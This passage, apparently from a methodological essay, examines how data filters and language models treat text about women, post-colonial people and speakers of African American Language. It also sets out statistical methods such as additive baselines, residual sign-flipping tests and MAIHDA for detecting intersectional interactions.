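| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The method counts only people who have a Wikidata entry and, because the search goes through Wikipedia, an article there. The table therefore omits people such as a nurse quoted in a local newspaper, or anyone a page calls only "a Nigerian woman". The figures describe how filters treat text about fairly well-known people, who are already a skewed sample.

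### The Shutterstock list

The Shutterstock list (spelled "Shutterstack" in the paper) removes 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Among post-colonial people, it removes 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men, a gap of 1.4 points. If the effects of gender and origin simply added together, the list would remove 1.6 + 4.2 − 2.3 = 3.5% of mentions of post-colonial women, half a point more than it does.

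The ratios show almost no interaction. The women's rate is 1.83 times the men's among Western people and 1.88 times among post-colonial people. Multiplying the ratios gives a predicted rate of 2.9% for post-colonial women, very close to the actual figure.

The amount of text that remains matters more for a model's training data. The list leaves 95.8% of Western women's mentions and 97.7% of Western men's, so the share kept for women is about 98% of the share kept for men. Among post-colonial people, the figure is about 99%. Before filtering, the web pages already mentioned men more than three and a half times as often as women. Filtering lowered women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%.

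Much of the gap may come from mentions of pornographic actors. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. "Model" was similarly prominent among the post-colonial women whose mentions were removed. Men's occupations were much the same before and after filtering.

The Western gap of 1.9 points is about 420 mentions per sample, so a few hundred mentions of pornographic actresses could account for most of it. An auditor could recount without them to see whether the list also removes more text about female politicians than about male ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such content is not necessarily bad, but point out that it leaves fewer mentions of particular groups of women.

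### "Slave" and "married to"

The Hatebase list targets racist and misogynist language. Its five most frequent matches in the samples were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" is presumably on the list because it occurred in hateful tweets, but it is also a standard phrase in biographies. If pages mention marriage more often for women, as Wikipedia does for some groups, filtering with the list will remove more harmless sentences about women. Filtering on "slave" would similarly remove historical writing as well as abuse.

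Of the five harm filters, only this one affects post-colonial women most. It removes 0.9% of their mentions, 0.2 points more than the additive prediction of 0.7%. But the published rates are rounded to one decimal place, and rounding four numbers can shift this interaction by up to 0.2 points, so its true value could be anywhere from zero to 0.4 points.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the harm filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The only exception within each origin is Perspective, which removes 0.11% of mentions of both post-colonial women and post-colonial men. The conclusion does not hold across origins, because Hatebase removes 0.6% of mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5% of mentions of Western women.

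### Quality filters

The Wikipedia-based quality filter removes far more text. Post-colonial men lose 2.1 percentage points more than Western men, while post-colonial women lose 1.5 points less than Western women. Because the effect of origin reverses between men and women, there is an interaction on both scales. The additive prediction for post-colonial women is 17.2 + 12.7 − 15.1 = 14.8%, which is 3.6 points more than they actually lose.

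The filter disadvantages post-colonial people only among men, and a comparison by origin alone would hide this. When women and men are pooled, the filter removes 15.7% of mentions of post-colonial people and 14.6% of mentions of Western people, so an auditor would report that it disadvantages post-colonial people in general.

The result also depends on the trusted source. When Stranisci and Hardmeier replaced Wikipedia with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, post-colonial men lost less than Western men, while post-colonial women lost slightly more than Western women. The additive prediction for post-colonial women was 31.1%, and their actual loss was 2.3 points higher. With Wikipedia, their loss was 3.6 points lower than predicted.

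Chance could explain some of this. The researchers trained each classifier on a single set of 100,000 documents and did not report how much the removal rates varied between the five samples. A quality filter also keeps or drops whole documents, including every mention in them, so a few long pages could shift the rate for a group with only 5,292 mentions.

Both quality filters removed more text about men than about women. The OpenWebText filter raised women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%, while the Shutterstock list, a harm filter, lowered it by about a tenth as much. An auditor who tested only harm filters would conclude that filtering lowers women's share, but a developer who also applied the OpenWebText filter could still raise it overall.

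Quality filters increased the share of sentences in the text that harm filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, and the Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the flagged ones.

### Sentences about women and transgender people

Searching for words such as "woman", "transgender" and the names of nationalities can find mentions of people who have no Wikidata entry. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of search with name matching. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

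These percentages are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. This makes the groups hard to compare. If the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, all because of the Shutterstock list, that group's rate is 100%. If they flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group, half of them because of the list, the rate is 50%, even though the list removes five times as many sentences about that group.

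Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes "a Black woman singing aggressively about sexual gratification". The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not apply to filtered text in general. They also analysed gender and region separately, so the study cannot show whether the filters treat women from different regions differently.

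### African American Language

Filters can also remove what a group's members write. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) looked for African American Language, their term for African American English, in 12 training corpora. A classifier built from tweets identified it in 0.007% of the documents in the RedPajama corpus and 0.18% of those in RedPajama-v2, which its creators filtered less.

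Even these shares are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out. The share was lowest, at 23%, among the documents the classifier was most confident about. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts in the filtered corpus that did contain features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

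C4 exists with and without the Shutterstock list, so the list's effect on African American Language can be calculated. The corpus has about 395 million documents without the list and 365 million with it. The classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in the first version and 280,604 in the second. The list removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, but less than 8% of documents overall.

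Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a trusted source, even though its articles are mostly in White Mainstream English.

### What a second axis would add

The 37% loss could be an average of very different losses for women and men. If the dialect documents came equally from both, the list might have removed 50% of the men's and 24% of the women's, or the reverse. A toxicity classifier might remove more of the men's writing if it was trained on labels like these, because annotators applied the "hateful" label mainly to tweets that resembled African American men's. A list of sexual words might remove more of the women's writing if they wrote more about sexual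 health.

Gender imbalance could also be present before any filtering. At least 12% of the African American Language documents in C4 share phrases with hip hop lyrics. If most of those lyrics are by men, a model will learn the dialect disproportionately from male performers. Adding more documents from the same sources would then increase the amount of African American Language without increasing women's share of it.

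To add the second axis, auditors need to know who wrote each page, but web pages seldom include this information. Guessing an author's gender from the wording would introduce the same errors that affected the audits of tweets. Some personal websites have an "about me" page, and Lucy and colleagues used such self-descriptions in a 2024 study of filters, which Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite. These labels come from the writers themselves, but people who describe themselves are not typical of everyone who writes online.

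### Comparing models with human writers

These disparities affect a model's users only if they influence what it writes. One way to check is to measure the same gap in human and generated text, as Wan and Chang did with their classifier for agentic and communal sentences. For each gender, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones, then subtracted the women's result from the men's. A positive gap means that the text describes men as more agentic than women.

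| Gap between men and women, in points | Human writers | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Reviews of professors | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | no human letters | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Wan and Chang conclude that the models show more gender bias than human writers. The results for reviews support this, but for biographies only Mistral had a larger gap than the human writers, and by less than a point. Wan and Chang had no human-written reference letters, so they instead used letters that language models had written from detailed accounts of people's lives. The gap in those letters was 4.6 points, but it doesn't measure bias in human-written letters.

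The two sets of biographies also cover different occupations. The human-written ones cover 28, including dentists, pastors and painters, while the models' cover 12, including students, chefs and athletes. In the human-written biographies, the gap ranged from 31.6 points for pastors to −17.5 for painters, so a different mix of occupations could easily change the average gap by more than the difference between the models and the human writers.

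The reviews also differ in style, with about 78% of sentences agentic in the human reviews and 34% in ChatGPT's. Every prompt stated the professor's race and gender, which students seldom mention in a review, so the larger gaps may partly reflect how the models respond to these cues.

The gender gap in agency in the models' biographies varied by race, but this pattern can't be checked against the human-written biographies, which have no race labels. In all three models, the gap was largest for Hispanic people, at 13 to 14 points. ChatGPT's gap was 8.2 points for white people and 3.4 for Black people. Its biographies of Black and Hispanic women scored almost equally low in agency, but those of Black men also scored low, so the gap for Black people was small. These differences could come from web text, from later training or from the five names used to represent each group.

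### Tracing a model's bias to its corpus

Models with published training data allow a more direct test. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different stages of training. It used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model shows bias if it generally gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

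For each pair, they also calculated whether "Italy" had a higher PMI (the measure used for adjectives in the Caribbean newspapers) with "lazy" or with "diligent" in the corpus. They then tested whether stronger stereotypes in the corpus correlated with stronger bias toward those stereotypes in the models, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, but appeared within the first 2,000 steps and persisted. In one model, most of the bias developed in the first 7% of initial training, and later training to make the model a useful assistant changed it little.

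Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their training data, because a correlation cannot prove that the word pairs caused the bias. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of test sentences but moved the race scores in opposite directions. On one set of test sentences, keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score raised bias by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

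Those changes may be partly due to chance. When the researchers compared ten smaller models trained on identical data from different random starting points, scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance alone varied by 19.4 points. Comparing single models would probably not detect the effect of a filter that changes women's share of mentions by a fraction of a point, as the Shutterstock list did.

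All of these tests treat one kind of bias at a time. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines race and gender in combination, using an older model trained on hospital notes. For each group, it compares the probability the model assigns to words such as "requested" or "declined" with how often those words appear in the notes. In 12 of 15 results for Black patients, the difference in the model's predictions was in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. For example, "declined" was more frequent in Black patients' notes, but the model assigned it a lower probability for both Black women and Black men.

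The corpus figures for each word are identical for Black women and Black men, so they apparently combine the two groups. Only the model's side of the comparison is therefore intersectional. The comparison still shows that auditors cannot assume a model will reproduce the differences in its training text. The model may have kept associations from the general text it was trained on first, or the test sentences may have used the words differently from the notes.

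*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines language models' summaries of interviews about people's lives. The summaries reused interviewees' wording about equally across groups, but preserved meaning better for some groups than for others. One version of Llama did better for white men than for Black men and women, and another did better for white men than for white women. Qwen did worst for Black men. The study suggests that white men's overrepresentation in training data may contribute to these differences, but does not test this. Overrepresentation alone would not explain why the disadvantaged group changed from model to model.

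The 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared could provide a better test. A researcher could write sentences about all four groups in a two-by-two table, measure each group's associations in each corpus, and check whether the models' interactions change with those in the data. The researcher would need several models for each corpus to separate the effect of the text from that of the random starting point.

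## Testing whether a combination differs from the sum of its parts

Many audits call a combination of attributes intersectional if people with that combination fare worse than people with only one of the attributes. Two disadvantages that simply add up always satisfy this rule, so satisfying it doesn't show that they interact.

The rule can also miss a real interaction. In the WikiBio figures, Transnational women are 5.16 events behind Western men, but Western women are 12.35 behind. The rule would therefore detect no intersectional effect, although the interaction is 11.17 events.

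False alarms also occur when auditors measure several things at once. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's ratings of a Hindu man as the baseline. Suppose the model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is rated 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so the straight-line distance between her ratings and the baseline is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. This is larger than the distance for either attribute alone, so auditors using the rule would report an interaction where there is none.

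When two effects of equal size add, their combination is larger than either one alone whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. The angle is 0 degrees if both attributes change the same answers in the same direction, 90 if they change unrelated answers, and 180 if they cancel out. Comparing the combination with each effect alone therefore mostly detects whether the two biases point in roughly the same direction. Rahul and colleagues count Tan and Celis's tests of name associations among the audits that rely on this comparison.

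### An additive baseline for 738 pairs

To build a better test, Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They had 13 openly available language models rate each persona on 82 questionnaire statements, such as "This person is the life of the party". They then tested 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender" with "queer". Each pair appeared in at least 50 personas.

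A regression supplies the additive prediction for each persona:

predicted answer = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

Each term in the regression is the separate effect of one attribute, and no term represents a combination. The residual is the actual answer minus the prediction. For each question, the researchers average the residuals of all personas who share a pair of values. The length of the resulting vector across questions is the additive residual distance, which is zero, apart from noise, if the effects of the two attributes simply add. The regression includes all six attributes because a pair of values shared by many poor personas could otherwise appear to show an interaction.

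The next step is to find out how large a distance chance alone could produce. Earlier audits shuffled the identities among the texts or people, but this removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction. Real data contain those separate effects, so they nearly always look unusual compared with shuffled data.

Rahul and colleagues instead keep each persona's predicted answers and randomly reverse the sign of its residuals. An interaction pushes the residuals of a whole pair in the same direction, so the random signs cancel it and leave the separate effects in place. They repeat this 2,000 times, each time recording the largest standardised distance among the 738 pairs. A pair counts as an interaction only if its distance in the original data exceeds 95% of these maxima.

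They compared the methods on synthetic datasets, some with no interactions and some with interactions that they had planted.

| Method | False flags per dataset, nothing planted | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each part, shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Worse than each part, reversed residuals | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive residual distance, reversed residuals | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

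Reversing the residuals eliminates the old rule's false alarms, but the rule still misses two thirds of the planted interactions. The researchers point out that the 84% somewhat overstates the new method's performance, because the planted pattern was one that the method had already found in real answers.

A more neutral comparison varied the direction of the interaction. When a moderate interaction moved a group further in the direction of its combined separate effects, the old rule detected 43% of cases and the new one 38%. When the interaction was at a right angle to that direction, the old rule detected none and the new one 53%. Much of the new method's advantage therefore depends on measuring several things at once. Right angles are impossible with a single measure such as article length, but the old rule still fails when the effects offset each other, as they do for the Transnational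 writers.

In the models' real answers, the old rule with shuffled identities flagged an average of 7.1% of the 738 pairs, and the additive method flagged 3.0%. Only about 9 pairs per model were on both lists, so a stricter threshold would not have fixed the old rule. The strongest interactions combined gender identity with sexual orientation. Models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than expected from the separate effects, though the typical difference in anxiety was only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21. This effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts, and only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared in a fresh sample of personas.

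### From designed personas to a corpus

This was an audit of model answers to designed personas. A corpus is harder to test because real attributes are correlated, whereas the researchers could assign a persona's class independently of its gender. If nearly all the athletes in a corpus belong to one group, no regression can reliably separate the effect of being an athlete from that of being in the group. The personas had a similar problem with religion, which depended on caste, so the researchers could not test the two together.

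Many combinations of caste and class had too few personas to test, and no pair involving caste showed an interaction in more than 4 of the 13 models. The researchers then varied only the caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor) in individual descriptions. Comparing the four versions revealed an interaction in 12 models. A corpus auditor cannot have the original writers produce four versions of a text, such as a novelist's Wikipedia biography, so matching is the closest substitute.

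Unequal group sizes also distort the residuals. An additive regression fitted to the WikiBio averages follows the largest groups closely because they contribute most of the data. It leaves Transnational women 6.4 events above their prediction and Western women only 1.3 below theirs. Ranking the groups by residual would therefore single out Transnational women, although Western women have the unusual average. If the four groups were the same size, every residual would be 2.8 events in magnitude.

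Reversing the signs of residuals also assumes that positive and negative ones are equally likely. Article lengths don't fit this assumption, because a few articles are extremely long. Using the logarithm of length makes the residuals more symmetric, but the test is then about ratios instead of differences.

The texts must also be independent. Twenty notices from one newspaper issue may repeat each other, so an auditor should reverse their residuals together. Rahul and colleagues tried this with personas who shared one of 50 background scenes, and 75 to 100% of the flagged pairs remained flagged. However, with so few scenes, the false alarm rate was less reliable.

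### The standard error of a four-group interaction

For a single measure and a two-by-two table, a simpler test is enough. The standard error of the interaction is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄)

where *s* is the standard deviation within each group and *n* is the number of people in it. WikiBio does not give standard deviations, but if each were 40 events, the standard error would be

40 × √(1/28,036 + 1/12,413 + 1/5,471 + 1/2,470) = 1.06

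The interaction of 11.17 is more than ten times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9.1 to 13.3. Doubling the assumed standard deviation would still leave it more than five standard errors from zero. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, although the calculation cannot rule out confounders or labelling errors.

Transnational women are only 5% of the writers, but 58% of the variance in this estimate comes from them. The largest group, Western men, makes up 58% of the writers and contributes 5% of the variance. Doubling the number of Western men would reduce the standard error only to 1.05, while doubling the number of Transnational women would reduce it to 0.90. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on finding and checking members of the smallest group.

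Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a single-axis gap. On the same assumptions, the pooled gap between women and men has a standard error of 0.39. Estimating the interaction equally precisely would take about seven times as many biographies. Even with four groups of equal size, it would take four times as many.

The *n* in the formula should be the number of independent cases, which is often smaller than the number of texts. In the study of abuse towards the 2020 candidates for Congress, women of colour received 90 more abusive tweets per 1,000 than the additive model predicted. If candidates' rates typically varied by 100 per 1,000 within each group, the standard error based on the 292 candidates would be 27. The interval would run from about 37 to 143, so the interaction would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

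### Rounded answers and yes-or-no labels

Questionnaires produce another kind of false alarm because their answers are whole numbers. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a persona has a hidden score of 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answers therefore show an interaction even though the hidden effects are additive.

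On rounded data with no planted interactions, the additive method raised at least one false flag in 20.0% of datasets, instead of the intended 5%. The figure rises to 40.0% if flags on pairs where rounding itself created a large interaction also count as false. The other published methods did worse. The PERMANOVA test raised false flags in 73.3% of datasets, and separate regressions on each question did so in more than 99%.

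Reducing degrees of hostility to a yes-or-no label can create an apparent interaction between two features. Suppose annotators label a tweet hateful only when its perceived hostility passes a threshold, and that dialect and a masculine style each make it seem somewhat more hostile. Many tweets with both features could pass the threshold even if few with only one did. The percentages labeled hateful would then show an interaction, even though the combination did not affect perceived hostility beyond the sum of the two separate effects. Logistic regression, which Kim and colleagues used on their tweets, allows for such a threshold if its assumptions about the underlying hostility scores are right.

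The interaction in the labels would still have consequences, since software deletes tweets based on their labels, but it would be weak evidence of a separate stereotype about African American men.

### More groups, more false alarms

An auditor who tests 738 pairs at the usual 5% level should expect about 37 significant results by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.00007. Rahul and colleagues instead compare each result with the largest that chance produces across all the tests, which is less likely to miss real interactions when the tests overlap. With either method, each added comparison makes a real interaction harder to establish, so it helps to choose a few comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

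Testing too few groups can also hide bias. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine software that approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of all men, women, Black people and white people. Separate audits by gender and by race would therefore show equal approval rates, even though the software rejects every Black woman and every white man.

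An auditor also cannot demand equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect software is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by relatively simple rules about protected attributes, such as race and gender. They prove that finding an unfairly treated group is still computationally hard in the worst case, though standard machine-learning methods can often do it in practice.

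The number of groups grows very quickly as attributes are combined. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population and requiring the result to stay below a set tolerance. This keeps noisy estimates from dominating the audit, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for minorities.

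Non-white women are about 0.26% of the people in the Caribbean newspaper corpus. With a tolerance of 0.01, a filter would pass the test even if it deleted every mention of them and kept every mention of everyone else. The test also discourages collecting more data. Suppose a filter's retention rate is 70 percentage points lower for text about one group than for text about people overall. If the group is 1% of the corpus, its weighted gap is 0.007 and the filter passes. If the auditor finds more text and the group rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the same filter fails.

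Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to set one standard for every group and decide whether the data must show that a tool meets it or that it falls short. Suppose an auditor wants a tool for guessing gender to be right at least 70% of the time in each group, and one group has only 20 people. Under what they call the optimist's model, the tool passes unless the data show that it falls short, so 11 correct guesses are enough. Under the pessimist's model, the tool passes only if the data show that it meets the standard, which takes 17 correct guesses. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian test for very small ones.

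### MAIHDA

Health researchers often handle many small groups with a multilevel model called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. It treats each combination of attributes as a setting that people belong to, much as pupils belong to a school:

outcome = additive prediction + group's departure + individual's difference

The group's departure is its interaction. The model does not estimate each departure from that group's data alone. It first estimates how much departures vary across all groups, then pulls each one towards zero. If *u* is the variance of the departures, *e* the variance between individuals and *n* the size of the group, the share of the observed departure that remains is

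*u* / (*u* + *e*/*n*)

Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, analyze a simulated survey of blood sugar in 33,000 people, divided into 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age. Additive effects explain 91.4% of the variance between groups, leaving a between-group variance *u* of 0.80 and a within-group variance *e* of 90.27. The model therefore keeps 8% of a group's observed departure from the additive prediction if the group has 10 people, 47% if it has 100, and 90% if it has 1,000.

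Pulling estimates towards zero protects against reading too much into data from a handful of people, but it also makes real interactions in small groups hard to see. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority, since the model will then systematically pull that minority's estimates further towards zero. The method doesn't prevent all false alarms either. Rahul and colleagues ran MAIHDA on 30 datasets of rounded answers and found at least one false alarm in 29 of them.

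Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, tested several methods on simulated data with 192 groups and known interactions. With 2,000 or 5,000 people, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the methods that allowed for interactions, but no better than an additive regression, which ignored them. With about ten people per group, estimating interactions can introduce as much error as leaving them out. With 50,000 people or more, most of the methods that allowed for interactions were more accurate than the additive regression.

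Regressions with a term for every combination sometimes failed to produce an answer. With 2,000 people, a common outcome and only categorical attributes, just 16.7% of them produced one.

MAIHDA would not suit a two-by-two audit, because four groups are too few to estimate how much departures vary. It could suit Wikipedia biographies grouped by gender, country and occupation. Researchers still disagree about what its results reveal about intersectional disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues raised concerns about this, and that Evans and colleagues replied that the concerns were unfounded.

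### Choosing the axes

Evans and colleagues recommend choosing axes that matter for the outcome and are well recorded in the data. In their example, using 18 income bands instead of 4 would raise the number of groups from 384 to 1,728, many of them tiny, with an average of 19 people in each.

Adding a third axis to the WikiBio analysis would make its estimates less precise. If an auditor split each of the four groups evenly into earlier and later birth years to test whether the interaction changed, the standard error of that change would be 2.12 events, twice that of the original interaction. An uneven split would make it larger. Label errors also accumulate as axes are added. If software assigns each of three attributes correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it puts only 73% of people in the right group.

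Dividing people into more groups does not necessarily reveal more inequality. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, analysed a survey of over 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations and found no significant relationship between the number of groups and the share of total variance that lay between groups.

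### A null result in news summaries

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) tested whether language models treat people differently when summarising news. The researchers replaced the names in newswire articles with names that suggest Black or white people, making 20 versions of each article. Seven summarisers then processed the articles, first with gender assigned at random and then with each of the four pairings of Black and white women and men.

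One measure was whether a summary was more likely to mention people of one race than of the other. Six of the seven models showed little or no such bias when gender was random. The exception, a version of BART trained on BBC articles, was more likely to mention people with Black-sounding names. The researchers found "no evidence of intersectional effects" on any of their measures.

They did not estimate an interaction, but the scores for that version of BART allow a rough estimate. The odds that a summary mentioned a person differed between the races by a factor of 1.11 when everyone was a man and 1.12 when everyone was a woman. If BART favoured Black-sounding names in both cases, there was almost no interaction between race and gender in the odds ratios. The confidence intervals are wide enough to be consistent with an interaction of around 10% in either direction as well.

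Steen and Markert strengthened their null result for gender by checking that the method could detect a bias. When they told one model to focus on women, its bias score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. They did not run this check for race or for the combination. They also warn that a model can easily summarise news by keeping to the opening sentences, which leaves it little room to favour anyone, so other tasks might give different results.

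An auditor who finds no significant interaction should publish the interval as well as the test result. An interval from −1 to 1 event would rule out an interaction large enough for readers to notice, but one from −15 to 15 would rule out very little.

### Power, history and the need for a baseline

Some critics think that better statistics do not address the main problem. Ovalle and colleagues found that only 30% of the papers they reviewed that treated bias as purely statistical discussed power or social context. Few papers in the review explained why some groups were scarce in the data. Ovalle and colleagues accept additive methods as useful "insofar as they enable structural inquiry".

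Rahul and colleagues start from Crenshaw's article, which describes Black women's experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". They argue that an audit claiming to have found this in data has to calculate the sum. They call their test a working definition rather than the theory's own, and say that a flagged pair still needs a separate judgement about harm.

Evans and colleagues separate the theory from the statistics more sharply. They regard intersectionality as a framework for asking questions, and write that failing to find a significant interaction "says nothing about the validity of intersectionality". If so, a significant interaction in an audit does not prove the theory either; it is a finding about a particular measure in a particular corpus.

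The two sides are mostly compatible. An auditor needs a baseline to support the claim that Black women suffer more than the sum of two biases, because that claim is about quantities. Explaining the result requires historical information that the baseline does not contain.

The scarcity that critics describe also weakens statistical tests. When General Motors had only one Black woman at its St. Louis plant, no test of wages or promotions could have found an interaction there, because discrimination had kept the group too small to test. Similarly, a test on existing biographies cannot detect editors' refusal to write others, and its standard error grows as they exclude more people.

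### When disadvantages simply add

A group can be treated unfairly even when the interaction is zero. If the two gaps in WikiBio had added up, the interaction would have been zero, but Transnational women would have been 16.33 events behind Western men instead of 5.16.

In the simulated health survey, additive effects explain 92.2% of the variance between groups in diabetes risk, on the log-odds scale the model uses. Yet the predicted share of people with diabetes ranges from 4.9% among young white women with degrees and high incomes to 40.5% among older Black women with little schooling and fairly low incomes. An auditor who reported only that interactions were small would leave out this eightfold difference.

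Interactions matter more for choosing a remedy. If the gaps are additive, closing the gender gap and the origin gap separately also brings the doubly disadvantaged group level with everyone else. Otherwise, a uniform correction can create a new gap. For example, adding 12.35 events to every woman's biography in WikiBio would bring Western women level with Western men, but it would put Transnational women 11.17 events ahead of Transnational men.
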